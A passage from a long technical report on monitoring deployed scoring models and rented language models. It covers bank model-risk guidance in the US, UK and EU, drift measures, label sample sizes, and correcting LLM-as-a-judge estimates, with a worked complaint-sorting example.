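| Scores of harmful messages | 0.9, 0.8, 0.7, 0.4 | 0.45, 0.4, 0.35, 0.2 | 0.9, 0.3, 0.7, 0.2 |
| Scores of harmless messages | 0.6, 0.3, 0.2, 0.1 | 0.3, 0.15, 0.1, 0.05 | 0.6, 0.8, 0.1, 0.4 |
| Average score | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.50 |
| Messages flagged | 4 | 0 | 4 |
| Harmful messages flagged | 3 of 4 | 0 of 4 | 2 of 4 |
| AUC | 0.94 | 0.94 | 0.56 |

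Update A has kept its ranking, and a cut-off of 0.25 would restore every old decision. The damage in B does not show up in the average score or the number of flags, and no new cut-off can repair it. Testing only on harmful messages would repeat the mistake of the all-prime test, because it would make A look much worse than B.

Without labels, the deployer can compare each message's old and new scores. The rank correlation between them is 1 for update A and 0.45 for update B. A low correlation shows that the order has changed, but, as with Perspective, the deployer needs labels to tell whether the new order is worse.

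Comparing the same cases before and after also makes small changes easier to detect. Chen and colleagues gave GPT-4 467 visual puzzles, and its accuracy rose by about 2 percentage points between March and June. If they had given each version different puzzles, the standard error of the difference would have been 2.9 points. But more than 90% of the answers were identical, so at most 47 puzzles could have changed between right and wrong, and the standard error is at most √47 / 467, or 1.5 points. The paired test is therefore about twice as precise, though the gain could still be chance.

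Some answers will change between runs even if the model stays the same. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites rates of 2.8% and 7.0%, from Chen and colleagues' work, at which a version gave a different answer when asked again. At those rates, 14 to 35 answers would change in a set of 500 anchor cases. A deployer should therefore run the set several times at launch to measure the normal variation, and later check the direction of any changes. If 40 answers change and 32 of them go from right to wrong, the model has almost certainly got worse at the task, whereas 20 changes in each direction would be no sign of a net loss.

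For *Robustness of Chatbot LLM Judgments of Presidential Actions and Hypothetical Reforms*, Vasilyev (2026) asked five chatbot configurations to judge the same 55 US policies twice a day from September 13 to October 12, 2026, and to give a confidence from 1 to 5. After Mistral moved the account to a new interface on September 27, its chatbot's average confidence about past presidential actions fell from 4.05 to 2.92 and stayed low. On five days in the week before Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5, the older Opus 5 gave neutral judgments far more often than usual. At its "high" effort setting, it gave 8% of the actions a score of zero, compared with 0.3% on the other days before the release. The cause is unknown, and the interface gave no sign of a change.

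The policies have no agreed correct scores, so we cannot tell from the study whether Mistral's lower confidence was better calibrated. Answers differed more between consecutive days than within a day, most likely because Vasilyev shuffled the list every day. Anyone using an anchor set should therefore keep the cases in the same order each time or send each case in a separate request.

Even a labelled anchor set does not directly measure calibration on live cases. If half its messages are harmful but only 1% of live ones are, a well-calibrated model will look as if it underestimates risk on the set. The deployer can instead use the anchor set to match old scores to new ones. If its live records show that an old score of 0.8 meant a 70% risk, and update A turns 0.8 into 0.4, then 0.4 should now mean a 70% risk. This assumes that the live cases have not changed and that the update shifts their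 scores in the same way as those of the anchor cases.

Running the anchor set alongside a PSI on live scores helps check the first of those conditions. If the live scores shift but the anchor scores do not, the cases have probably changed. If both shift on the same day, the deployer should first suspect that the provider changed the model.

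## The 2026 US bank guidance and its exclusion of generative AI

US federal guidance on monitoring banks' models covers credit scorecards and most machine learning. Since April 2026, it has excluded generative AI, which produces text or other content, and agentic AI, which takes actions on a user's behalf. A bank that rents a language model therefore has to work out most of the monitoring itself.

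Three agencies issued the new guidance: the Federal Reserve, the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC) and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks. It replaced guidance from 2011. On the same day, the OCC withdrew its 1997 advice on credit scoring (OCC, *Model Risk Management*, 2026).

### Ranking and calibration in the earlier guidance

The withdrawn advice, the OCC's *Credit Scoring Models* (1997), describes all three changes in the loan example. Suppose a score of 200 used to mean 60 good accounts for each bad one and now means 30. The share of bad accounts at that score has roughly doubled, from 1.6% to 3.2%. If the ratio of good to bad accounts halves at every score, the model still ranks customers as well as before, and the OCC noted that developers often call a model valid for that reason. If the ratio also rises less steeply with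 the score, the model has become worse at ranking.

The OCC had also seen marketing campaigns that lost far more than planned, although customers in each score range behaved much as the model predicted. More people with weak scores and fewer with strong scores had accepted the offer than the bank had expected.

The OCC told banks to produce population stability reports but set no limit for them. If a scorecard's results got worse, a bank could move its cut-off, lend to a narrower group or replace the scorecard, which might take 12 to 24 months. It could also do nothing if it was reasonably sure the change was temporary.

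The Federal Reserve and OCC's *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2011), known as SR 11-7, covered all of a bank's models. The agencies expected banks to check a model's design, monitor it in use and compare its outputs with what happened, which they called outcomes analysis. Monitoring included checking the data and code, comparing the model with alternatives and studying the cases where staff had overridden it. For outcomes analysis, the agencies advised using several tests, because some are better for checking how a model ranks cases and others for checking how accurate its forecasts are.

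Banks had to review each model at least once a year. If a model made long-range forecasts, the agencies wanted early-warning measures starting soon after launch, as well as a full backtest later.

When outcomes consistently fell outside limits the bank had set in advance, the guidance called for adjustment, recalibration or redevelopment. Another passage mentioned only redevelopment, which would be an expensive way to fix a model if default rates had doubled at every score. The agencies also wanted banks to test an adjusted model alongside the original, and to consider further changes or a complete redesign if the adjusted model did no better. The comparison could show that recalibration had left the ranking as poor as before, but only if the bank compared AUCs as well as calibration.

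### What changed in April 2026

The Federal Reserve's replacement, *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management* (SR 26-2), is much shorter and leaves more decisions to the bank.

| | SR 11-7 (2011) | SR 26-2 (2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Review of each model | At least once a year | No fixed interval |
| Outcomes outside the bank's thresholds | Adjustment, recalibration or redevelopment "is warranted" | The same remedies "may be warranted" |
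| Ranking and forecast accuracy | Different tests for each | No distinction |
| Early-warning measures for long forecasts | Expected | Not mentioned |
| Models from vendors | Monitoring by both bank and vendor, plus a contingency plan | Monitoring by the bank |
| Size of bank | No minimum | Mainly banks with over $30 billion in assets |
| Generative and agentic AI | Not mentioned | Outside the scope |

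How closely a bank monitors a model now depends largely on the model's materiality, which combines its purpose with its exposure (how much its output matters to the bank's decisions). A model that helps set capital for a large mortgage portfolio needs rigorous oversight. A bank may only need to list an immaterial model, monitor its performance and watch for conditions that would make it more important. How often the bank monitors a model also depends on the model's type and on how often new data arrive.

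The bank chooses its own measures and thresholds, and these determine which failures it will notice. If one bank acted only on the AUC and another only on total defaults, each would miss failures that the other detected. Neither policy conflicts with the text of SR 26-2, although both would have gone against the advice in SR 11-7 to use a range of tests.

SR 26-2 sets no numerical threshold for the PSI, the AUC or any measure of calibration, and neither did the 2011 or 1997 guidance. Lewis's PSI limits of 0.10 and 0.25 are therefore industry custom. A bank that writes them into its policy needs to justify why they suit its portfolio.

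The agencies do not explain how to choose among the remedies either. A bank could therefore respond to a loss of ranking quality by only recalibrating the model, which cannot restore the ranking.

The guidance still covers vendor models, even if the vendor keeps the code and data secret. A bank that buys credit scores should still compare them with the outcomes of its own loans. Sullivan & Cromwell's *Federal Banking Agencies Issue Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026) points out that the new text no longer explicitly requires a contingency plan for vendor models. The change matters for a bank that depends on a hosted model, because the provider can withdraw it.

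The guidance "does not set forth enforceable standards or prescriptive requirements", and supervisors will not criticise a bank merely for departing from it. They can still act if poor management of model risk leads to unsafe practices or breaks the law. A bank could therefore choose not to set an AUC threshold, but the guidance would not excuse reckless lending based on a failed model.

### The footnote on generative AI

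In a footnote, the agencies exclude generative and agentic AI models because they are "novel and rapidly evolving". They add that a bank's general risk management should determine the controls for any tool outside the guidance. The guidance still covers other kinds of AI, such as a boosted-tree model that predicts defaults.

Under this exclusion, a model's technology matters more than its task in determining whether the guidance applies. If a bank replaces a conventional fraud model with a language model that gives each payment a probability of fraud, the guidance no longer applies, even though the payments, decisions and eventual outcomes are the same. The agencies do not define generative AI, so it is less clear whether the guidance applies when a bank uses a language model to summarise each payment and feeds the summary into an ordinary logistic regression.

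In April, the agencies said they would issue a request for information "in the near future" on model risk management, including banks' use of generative and agentic AI. They had apparently not done so by early December. They are also seeking comment on separate proposed guidance about the risks of relying on other companies. That guidance, which also will not be binding, could affect how banks deal with AI providers. Newsroom America's *Four Federal Regulators Extend Comment Period on Third-Party Risk Management Guidance* (2026) gives the new comment deadline as December 16.

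### The OCC's framework for examiners

The OCC's *Super Intelligence* (2026), published on November 4, covers some of what the April guidance left out. The title is the US administration's term for all AI, including ordinary systems already in use. The framework helps OCC examiners assess how banks use AI in areas such as lending, payments and fraud detection. The OCC describes it as more applicable to generative and agentic AI because the April guidance already covers other models.

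Examiners are to give more weight to what could go wrong, how much the system can do on its own and how closely people supervise it than to its technical sophistication. The OCC gives the example of a simple rules-based agent that can start transactions, which could be riskier than an advanced model that only drafts internal documents.

Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026), a law firm's summary, describes the part on performance monitoring. A bank may match its metrics, thresholds, reporting and escalation to four features of each use:

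- the possible consequences
- the system's autonomy
- how much its performance normally varies
- how quickly it changes

A threshold set within a language model's normal variation would cause constant false alarms, and a yearly check is too infrequent for a hosted model that can change at any time.

The OCC also suggests monitoring both average performance and rare events that could cause serious harm. Random checks are poor at finding such events. If one answer in 10,000 would cause serious harm, a random sample of 500 has only about a 5% chance of including one. The bank would have to check about 30,000 answers for a 95% chance of finding one. For harms this rare, the bank needs targeted tests and a way for staff and customers to report problems. A good AUC or a low calibration error would not rule out such harms, since both summarise many cases.

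The framework creates no requirements. The OCC does not expect banks to use it to assess themselves, according to Newsroom America's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Examiners' Review of Super Intelligence Use* (2026), but banks can read it to see what examiners may ask. Examiners were already asking about AI in routine examinations by June, according to PYMNTS's *Bank Regulators Probe Industry Use of AI* (2026), which cites Reuters.

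### The dispute over the exclusion

Supporters of the exclusion argue that the 2011 guidance, SR 11-7, was a poor fit for language models. *Regulators' guidance on model risk leaves many questions unanswered*, an opinion article in American Banker, accepts much of this argument. It says that SR 11-7 suited statistical models that always give the same output for the same input, and that applying it rigidly to language models was slowing careful adoption. The American Bankers Association welcomed the new guidance for leaving room for responsible innovation.

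But the author objects that the agencies removed the old framework without replacing it. SR 11-7 made named people responsible for each model. A business process may now use several AI agents, with one agent's output becoming the next one's input, so an error can spread through all of them without anyone clearly being responsible for it. The article predates the OCC's framework, which gives examiners questions to ask about accountability but still sets no standard for banks.

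Others doubt the gap is so large. Stanley (2026), in *Regulatory silence on generative AI isn't a license for inaction*, argues that banks must still deal with the risks of generative AI, even though regulators have signalled that the technology is moving too fast for definitive guidance. Harker (2026), in *Bank examiners already have a good template for regulating AI*, argues that examiners already have some tools to make sure these systems operate safely.

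Some state officials want more oversight of AI than the federal guidance provides. *State bank examiners get a playbook for inspecting AI* (Pape, 2026) reports that the group representing state bank regulators has published its own examination questions and risk tiers for AI. State agencies supervise about 79% of US banks. State attorneys general have asked Congress to move in the opposite direction from the federal exclusion, according to *AGs warn Congress that AI threatens the financial system* (Pape, 2026).

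The argument about poor fit is convincing for text and agents, but much less so for scores. The 2011 definition of a model required a quantitative output, so a tool that only drafts letters was probably never covered. The exclusion matters more for language models that produce probabilities, and the old methods of outcomes analysis work well for those. Cruz and colleagues calculated the AUC and calibration error of 17 language models as one would for a logistic regression.

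Other parts of the old framework fit generative AI badly. A bank cannot easily check a model's design if the provider keeps the details secret, and the provider may update the model several times between yearly reviews. The agencies could have left out only the parts that do not work and kept outcomes analysis for any system whose scores can be compared with known later outcomes. Even so, the practical loss is limited, because the guidance is non-binding and contains no numerical limits.

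### Monitoring rules in the UK and the EU

The UK's Prudential Regulation Authority, the part of the Bank of England that supervises banks, does not exclude generative AI from its supervisory statement SS1/23, *Model risk management principles for banks*. The statement took effect on May 17, 2024, for banks permitted to use their own models to calculate capital requirements. Its definition of a model includes systems with qualitative outputs, so it can cover a language model that produces text. Like the US agencies, the Authority expects banks to set their own performance thresholds and to consider adjusting, recalibrating, redeveloping or replacing models. The statement gives no standard limits for the PSI or the AUC.

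The EU's AI Act, by contrast, creates legal duties that depend on what a system is used for. AI that assesses individuals' creditworthiness is high-risk, whether or not it is a language model. The provider must state the system's accuracy and how that accuracy was measured, then collect and analyse performance data for as long as the system is in use. A bank that uses the system must monitor it according to the provider's instructions and report problems, though it can meet the monitoring duty by following existing governance rules for banks. A bank that builds its own system also has the provider's duties. The Act sets no minimum AUC or maximum calibration error.

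These duties were to apply from August 2, 2026, but an amendment postponed them to December 2, 2027, as The National Law Review reported in July 2026. They do not cover lending to companies. The Act's recitals also exempt models that banks use under EU law to calculate their capital requirements. The ECB already requires banks to test those models every year.

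## A monitoring plan for a language model that sorts complaints

Since the US guidance sets no thresholds for language models, a firm that rents one might use the rules banks apply to their other models. An invented example shows how well those rules would work. A firm receives 20,000 complaints a month, and a rented language model gives each one a probability of being serious. Specialists can read 3,000 a month, so they take the top two score bands. The last two columns show two ways the model could go wrong.

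| Score band | Complaints | Stated probability | Serious at launch | Serious rate doubles | Ranking weakens |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest | 12,000 | 0.5% | 60 | 120 | 85 |
| Second | 5,000 | 2% | 100 | 200 | 110 |
| Third | 2,000 | 5% | 100 | 200 | 90 |
| Top | 1,000 | 14% | 140 | 280 | 115 |
| All | 20,000 | 2% | 400 | 800 | 400 |
| AUC | | | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.75 |
| Serious complaints the specialists miss | | | 160 | 320 | 195 |

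A trained reviewer labels a complaint by reading it and deciding whether it is serious. The firm can therefore have labels within days, while a lender waits a year. The reviewer judges the complaint as it arrived, so good handling cannot hide a serious case the way treatment hides a patient's risk. The main constraint is the reading, which the firm estimates takes five minutes and costs €5 per complaint.

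### How many labels each failure takes

The firm wants an 80% chance of detecting a real failure and accepts a 5% chance of a false alarm. For a change in the serious rate from p₀ to p₁, the number of random labels it needs is

n = (1.645 √(p₀(1 − p₀)) + 0.842 √(p₁(1 − p₁)))² / (p₁ − p₀)²

The constants 1.645 and 0.842 are the points of the normal distribution that correspond to 5% and 80%. For a rise from 2% to 4%, n is about 390, which requires about 33 hours of reading.

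A fall in the AUC takes far more. Hanley and McNeil (1982), in *The Meaning and Use of the Area under a Receiver Operating Characteristic*, give the standard error s of an AUC of size A, measured on n₁ serious and n₀ ordinary complaints:

s² = [A(1 − A) + (n₁ − 1)(Q₁ − A²) + (n₀ − 1)(Q₂ − A²)] / (n₁n₀)

Q₁ is the chance that two random serious complaints both outscore a random ordinary one, and Q₂ is the chance that one random serious complaint outscores two random ordinary ones. Both depend on the shape of the score distributions, but Hanley and McNeil found that A/(2 − A) is a good approximation for Q₁ and 2A²/(1 + A) is a good approximation for Q₂.

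There are 49 ordinary complaints for every serious one, so the last term dominates, and at an AUC of 0.75 s² is about 0.081/n₁. To detect a fall of 0.05, the firm needs (1.645 + 0.842) × s to be at most 0.05, which takes about 200 serious complaints. To find that many, the firm would have to label about 10,000 randomly chosen complaints, which is half a month's volume and more than 800 hours of reading.

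The approximation is slightly cautious. Calculating the variance directly from the four bands gives about 175 serious complaints, or 8,700 labels. But both figures ignore error in the launch AUC. If the firm had measured that AUC on only 200 serious complaints, it would now need about 1,760 more, or about 240 more if it had used 1,000 at launch. Hanley and McNeil's table gives 565 serious and 565 ordinary cases in each of two samples, because it allows for error in both AUCs and assumes equal numbers of each kind.

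### Where to spend the labels

The firm can label mostly complaints from the higher bands, where serious ones are much more common, if it reweights the results. Suppose it labels 200 complaints from each band and finds 1, 4, 10 and 28 serious ones. The raw rate is 43 in 800, or 5.4%. Weighting each band's rate by its share of all complaints gives 0.6 × 0.5% + 0.25 × 2% + 0.1 × 5% + 0.05 × 14%, which is the correct 2%.

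How much this saves depends on what the firm wants to measure:

| Sampling plan | Labels to detect the doubling | Labels to detect the weaker ranking |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 390 | 8,700 |
| Equal numbers from each band | 300 | 14,800 |
| Best mix of bands for each purpose | 270 | 6,300 |
| Specialists' 3,000 results, plus extra labels from the two lower bands | 120 extra | 4,300 extra |

Labelling equal numbers of complaints from each band would give a less precise estimate of the AUC than random sampling. A serious complaint in the lowest band lowers the AUC more than one in any other band, and when few complaints there are labelled, each serious one found gets a large weight. The estimate is most precise when about three quarters of the labels come from the lowest band. The cheapest plan uses the labels specialists already produce for the top two bands and spends the rest of the budget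 on complaints nobody would otherwise read.

Results on real data also vary. Marsigli and Lopez de Haro (2026), in *Label-Efficient Monitoring of Classification Models via Stratified Importance Sampling*, estimated classifiers' error rates by dividing cases into groups and sampling more of the cases whose scores suggested an error. On a proprietary dataset with an error rate of 0.44%, 500 labels chosen this way were as useful as about 3,200 random ones. On a credit-default dataset, 500 were as useful as about 700 random ones. On a small breast-cancer dataset, sampling by score without the groups did slightly worse than random sampling. They did not test these methods for estimating the AUC.

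### PSI on the scores

The usual PSI limits of 0.10 and 0.25 would mislead the firm. Suppose a faulty product moves 1,000 complaints a month from the lowest band to the top one. The model now predicts 535 serious complaints instead of 400, and the specialists have a third more urgent work. The PSI is 0.04, below the limit of 0.10, so the firm would take no action. If 6,000 complaints instead move from the lowest band to the second, the model predicts only 490 serious complaints, but the PSI is 0.44, high enough for the firm to consider rebuilding the model.

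A limit on the change in predicted serious complaints would put these two cases in the right order. Small batches of complaints would cause false alarms, as small loan portfolios do. *When Drift Detectors cry Wolf* (2026) found that such alarms were frequent below about 200 cases.

### Drift in text embeddings

A firm can also monitor the complaints themselves through their embeddings. An embedding is a list of several hundred numbers that a language model assigns to a text, so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. These lists have no natural division into the bins that the PSI needs. If the firm calculated a PSI for each position in the list, rotating the whole set of embeddings would change all of those values without changing the distance between any two texts, so Lewis's limits for the PSI have no meaning here.

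A more suitable measure is the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD), which compares the similarity of texts within each period with the similarity of texts from different periods. *Uncovering Drift in Textual Data* (Khaki, Aditya and colleagues, 2023) applied it at Amazon to a model that detects whether a sentence is about shopping. Over about three years of monthly data, the model's AUC tended to be lower when MMD was higher, with a correlation of −0.65.

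That is weaker evidence than it seems, because drift rose and the AUC fell over the period, and any two series with steady trends will correlate. Khaki and colleagues also showed that MMD rises when only the proportion of positive cases changes, which need not affect the AUC. An alarm could therefore mean that a larger share of complaints is serious and that the model still ranks them as well as before.

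Chang, Halder and colleagues (2023) tested embedding distances more directly in *Characterizing and Measuring Linguistic Dataset Drift*. They trained models to classify product reviews or to judge whether one sentence follows from another, then applied them to reviews of other products, reviews from later years or sentences from other sources. They used each text's distance from the training data to predict whether the model would classify it correctly. In the table, the AUC measures how well those predictions rank texts. The error is for predictions of overall accuracy, given as a percentage of the error from assuming that accuracy has not changed.

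| Embeddings | Measure | Other products | Later years | Other sources |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General-purpose | AUC | 0.56 | 0.56 | 0.51 |
| General-purpose | Error | 94% | 92% | 108% |
| From the trained classifier | AUC | 0.82 | 0.83 | 0.68 |
| From the trained classifier | Error | 82% | 237% | 142% |

The classifier's own embeddings rank texts well but are badly calibrated as predictors of accuracy. A firm that rents a model usually cannot see its internal embeddings, so it would have to use general-purpose ones, which are barely better than assuming no change in accuracy. The test was hard because accuracy fell by less than 2 percentage points on average in all three settings.

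The best results come from a test that damaged the models themselves, whereas a complaints monitor has to detect changes in the texts. *The Geometric Canary* (2026) added increasing amounts of noise to 26 embedding models and found correlations of about 0.93 between the drift in their embeddings and their loss of accuracy. Like the PSI, embeddings can also stay the same if a regulator decides that late refunds now count as serious. *Label-Free Detection of Governance Evidence Degradation in Risk Decision Systems* (2026) confirmed this limit for all its label-free measures.

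Embeddings are still useful for finding unfamiliar complaints to label. When Khaki and colleagues retrained another model on the texts that had drifted most, it wrongly accepted 60% of a set of difficult inputs, down from 73%. A firm that chooses complaints this way must reweight them before using their labels to estimate a rate.

### Zones and the Jeffreys test

The firm can easily adapt the Basel traffic light to the complaints by recalculating its boundaries of 5 and 10. If the firm labels 500 random complaints a month and the model predicts a 2% serious rate, yellow starts at 15 serious complaints and red at 23, using the same cumulative probabilities of 95% and 99.99%.

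| True serious rate | Green (0–14) | Yellow (15–22) | Red (23 or more) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 91.9% | 8.1% | 0.02% |
| 3% | 46.4% | 50.5% | 3.1% |
| 4% | 10.0% | 62.4% | 27.6% |

The independence assumption is safer here than in trading. One faulty product can cause hundreds of complaints, but the firm draws its 500 at random from the month's total, so the formula describes the sampling error well. The boundaries should follow the model's average predicted probability for that month, because the model is still working if a recall raises both the predicted and the actual rate to 4%.

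Even with a correct model, the firm has a 64% chance of at least one yellow month in a year, so a yellow month should lead to an inquiry rather than a new model. If the firm wants to check after every label, it needs an e-process instead of monthly zones.

The firm can also run the Jeffreys test on the same sample. With 17 serious complaints in 500 and a stated rate of 2%, p is about 0.02. The test is more useful on the specialists' results, which provide 3,000 labels a month at no extra cost. The model predicts 240 serious complaints among them, but when the ranking weakens there are only about 205. A 5% test for too few serious complaints would detect this about 79% of the time. The ECB's one-sided version tests only for too many, so the firm should run the test in both directions.

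A shortfall among the specialists' cases may mean that the ranking has weakened, but the specialists would also find about 204 if every kind of complaint became 15% less likely to be serious. The firm can distinguish these two explanations only by labelling complaints from the lower bands.

### The launch AUC and the cost of missed complaints

The ECB's comparison of the current AUC with the one at launch also works for a language model, but the firm would find too few serious complaints to run it every month. With 500 random labels a month, it would find about ten, so collecting 200 would take 20 months. It could instead run the comparison once a year on 4,300 extra labels. If the mix of complaints has changed, it should replace the launch AUC with the expected AUC.

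The firm can detect changes to the model with much less effort by using an anchor set that includes 200 serious complaints. Those complaints should come from a random sample. If the firm takes them from the specialists' files, the set will contain only cases that the old model scored highly, and a better model that finds different serious complaints may look worse.

On the ECB's financial scale, an error counts as major once it reaches 5% of risk-weighted exposure. For the complaints model, the closest equivalent is the number of serious complaints that the specialists miss. A 5% rise would mean eight more a month, which is too few to detect with any sample the firm could afford, so the firm needs a trigger based on its own costs.

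Suppose each missed complaint costs €1,000. The doubling then costs €160,000 a month, and the labels needed to detect it cost €1,950, so testing the total every month is worthwhile. The weaker ranking costs €35,000 a month. Detecting it costs about €43,500 with a random sample, or €21,500 with the cheaper plan. Even with the cheaper plan, a monthly test of the AUC would cost more than half as much as the failure, and in most months there would be no failure to find.

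### Labels from a judge model

The firm could have a second language model, called a judge, label all 20,000 complaints. Suppose the judge flags 90% of serious complaints and 3% of ordinary ones. If 2% of complaints are serious, it flags 0.9 × 2% + 0.03 × 98%, or 4.7%, of all complaints. A firm that treated 4.7% as the serious rate would think the rate had more than doubled.

There are three common ways to correct the figure using a small sample with human labels. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) uses the judge's sensitivity q₁ (90% here) and specificity q₀ (97%). If the judge flags a share p of all complaints, the Rogan-Gladen estimate of the true rate is

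(p + q₀ − 1) / (q₀ + q₁ − 1)

Prediction-powered inference (PPI) starts from p and subtracts the average difference between the judge's labels and the human ones. PPI++ starts from the human labels instead:

average human label + λ × (p − judge's average on the human-labelled sample)

The weight λ is near 0 for a useless judge and near 1 for an accurate one. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2026) gives the variance of each estimate. The next table uses its formulas to find how many human labels, combined with a judge, would give the same precision as 390 human labels alone.

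| | Judge clears 97% of ordinary complaints | Judge clears 99% |
|---|---|---|
| Share the judge flags | 4.7% | 2.8% |
| Human labels, no judge | 390 | 390 |
| Rogan-Gladen | 800 | 290 |
| PPI | 610 | 230 |
| PPI++ | 260 | 170 |

With the first judge, both older corrections need more human labels than ignoring the judge. The judge and the humans disagree on 3.1% of complaints, which is more than the 2% that are serious, so estimating the disagreement is harder than estimating the rate of serious complaints. PPI++ avoids this by giving the judge less weight, but it still saves only a third of the labels.

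These savings depend on a reasonably large sample of human labels. *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026) cites evidence that PPI can do worse than human labels alone when there are very few labels, and sets a minimum of 15 for its software. That minimum is far too low for a rare event. If 2% of complaints are serious, a random sample of 15 has a 74% chance of including no serious ones, in which case it can't be used to estimate how many the judge misses.

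Reusing a judge's old error rates is also risky. If its specificity slipped from 97% to 96%, the Rogan-Gladen estimate with the old figures would rise from 2% to 3.1%, even though the complaints had not changed. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) shows that such errors grow as Youden's J, which is q₀ + q₁ − 1, gets smaller. On biology questions, one judge had a J of 0.09 for answers from one model and 0.38 for answers from another. Using the same error rates for both models in that subject could lead to a confident but wrong conclusion about which is more accurate. A firm comparing replies before and after an update should therefore measure the judge's errors separately on each version.

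### When the judge drifts

If the share of flagged complaints rises, either the complaints or the judge may have changed. *Who Drifted* distinguishes a change in the judge from a change in the product it monitors by having the judge regularly rescore a fixed set of human-labelled items. One e-process tracks the live results, and another tracks the gap between the judge's scores and the human labels on the fixed items. If the second e-process raises an alarm before the first, or soon after it, the method attributes the change to the judge. If only the first raises an alarm, the method attributes the change to the product.

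Detecting a change in the judge depends heavily on how many fixed items are used and how often they are rescored. When one Gemini model replaced another as judge, using 200 fixed items and rescoring one after every five live items detected the change in all 60 runs. Using 50 and rescoring one after every 20 live items detected it in only 4 runs. In a test with a larger, simulated change, the method on the slower schedule attributed the change to the product rather than the judge in 48 of 60 runs, because the main alarm went off too long before the judge alarm.

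*PromptOps* (2026) points out that an unchanged judge can stop agreeing with people when the cases change. A judge may misread complaints about a new product while its scores on the fixed set of old complaints stay the same, so the firm also needs fresh human labels. *The Lifecycle of LLM-as-a-Judge for Large-Scale Recommendation Explanations* (2026) describes a weekly sample of about 300 items, covering each of the judge's possible decisions and weighted towards new content. The judge needs retuning if its agreement with people falls below a range based on how much people agree with each other. Agreement never fell below that range during a large online test, but reviewers kept finding problems that the agreement score had missed.

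### Free-text replies

Suppose the same model also drafts replies to the complaints. A draft without a stated probability has neither calibration nor ranking quality, and no later event shows whether it was good. The firm can still monitor an error rate if it turns quality into a yes/no question, such as whether a reply answers the complaint and promises only what the firm offers. The zones and PPI++ then work as before. If 10% of replies are faulty, a judge that catches 80% of them and clears 95% of good ones would save nearly half the human labels. The first complaints judge was more accurate but saved less because the event it detected was rarer.

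The human labels need checking too. *Designing Reliable LLM-as-a-Judge Measurement Systems for Multi-Turn Business Agents* (2026) describes a deployed system in which a person and an LLM judge independently assess each sampled conversation. If they disagree, a second reviewer sees both labels and decides. A drop in agreement leads to an investigation of both the reviewers and the judge.

Measures that need no labels take less work, but they can miss a collapse in quality. In *The Silent Cost of Conversation History in LLM Reasoning*, Şenol (2026) had three small, older models track budgets and stock levels through 100-turn conversations. Accuracy fell from about 0.6 to 0.1 within 20 turns. The coherence of the models' reasoning fell far less, and repeated answers became more similar in the one model tested for this. The models had settled on wrong figures and kept reasoning consistently from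 them.

Token probabilities may do better. *Entropy Sentinel* (Memoli Buffa and Del Corro, 2026) used them to predict a judge's average scores for different categories of user conversations. The correlation was as high as 0.91 for some models but much weaker for others. Since the method predicted a judge's scores, a firm would still need human labels to know whether the judge was right.

Few of these methods have a track record in daily use. *Monitoring Machine Learning Systems in Production* (Naveed, Pasquini and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 78 sources that present a monitoring approach or tool. Only nine of those sources evaluated it in live production, and 45 gave no formal evaluation.

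### Which banking rules carry over

| Banking rule | What carries over | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| PSI limits on output scores | Method only | 0.10 and 0.25 have no fixed relation to the number of serious complaints |
| PSI limits on text embeddings | Neither | The result depends on arbitrary bins, and embedding drift predicts lost accuracy poorly |
| Graded zones | Method only | The boundaries have to be recalculated for the sample size and predicted rate: 15 and 23 here, not 5 and 10 |
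| Jeffreys test | Method only | The ECB sets no pass mark, and the firm needs to test in both directions |
| AUC against the launch value | Method only | The formula works, but at a 2% rate it takes thousands of labels, so it suits yearly checks and anchor sets |
| Triggers based on financial consequences | Method only | 5% and 10% of risk-weighted exposure have no counterpart, but the firm can price missed complaints |

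### From alarm to action

When a monthly check raises an alarm, the firm should start with the cheapest explanations:

1. **Look for faults in the process.** Count missing scores and unreadable answers, and find out whether anyone has changed the prompt, the model version or the complaint form.
2. **Check the labels.** Have a second reviewer reread the complaints marked serious. If reviewers wrongly mark 1% of ordinary complaints as serious, a true rate of 2% looks like 3%. If a judge made the labels, rescore its fixed items and compare it with fresh human labels.
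3. **Rescore the anchor set.** If the scores have moved but the AUC has not, match the new scores to the old ones and reset the cut-offs. If the AUC has fallen, go back to the previous dated version or prompt while looking for a replacement.
4. **Compare totals.** If the anchor scores are steady, label about 400 new random complaints and compare the number of serious ones with the number predicted. If they agree, the mix of complaints may have changed, but there is no sign that the overall level of the probabilities is wrong.
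5. **Compare the score bands.** Use the specialists' results for the top two and extra labels for the others. If the serious rate has doubled in every band, adding about 0.7 to each log-odds roughly corrects the probabilities. This does not change which 3,000 complaints the specialists read, so they would still miss 320 serious ones. If they also read the second band, they would miss only 120, but they would have to read 8,000 complaints a month.
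6. **Repair the ranking if it has weakened.** Recalibration cannot do this. Try a prompt with a clearer definition of "serious", give the model more information about each case, or test another model. Compare the candidates on the same labelled complaints, including some from the lowest band, before switching.
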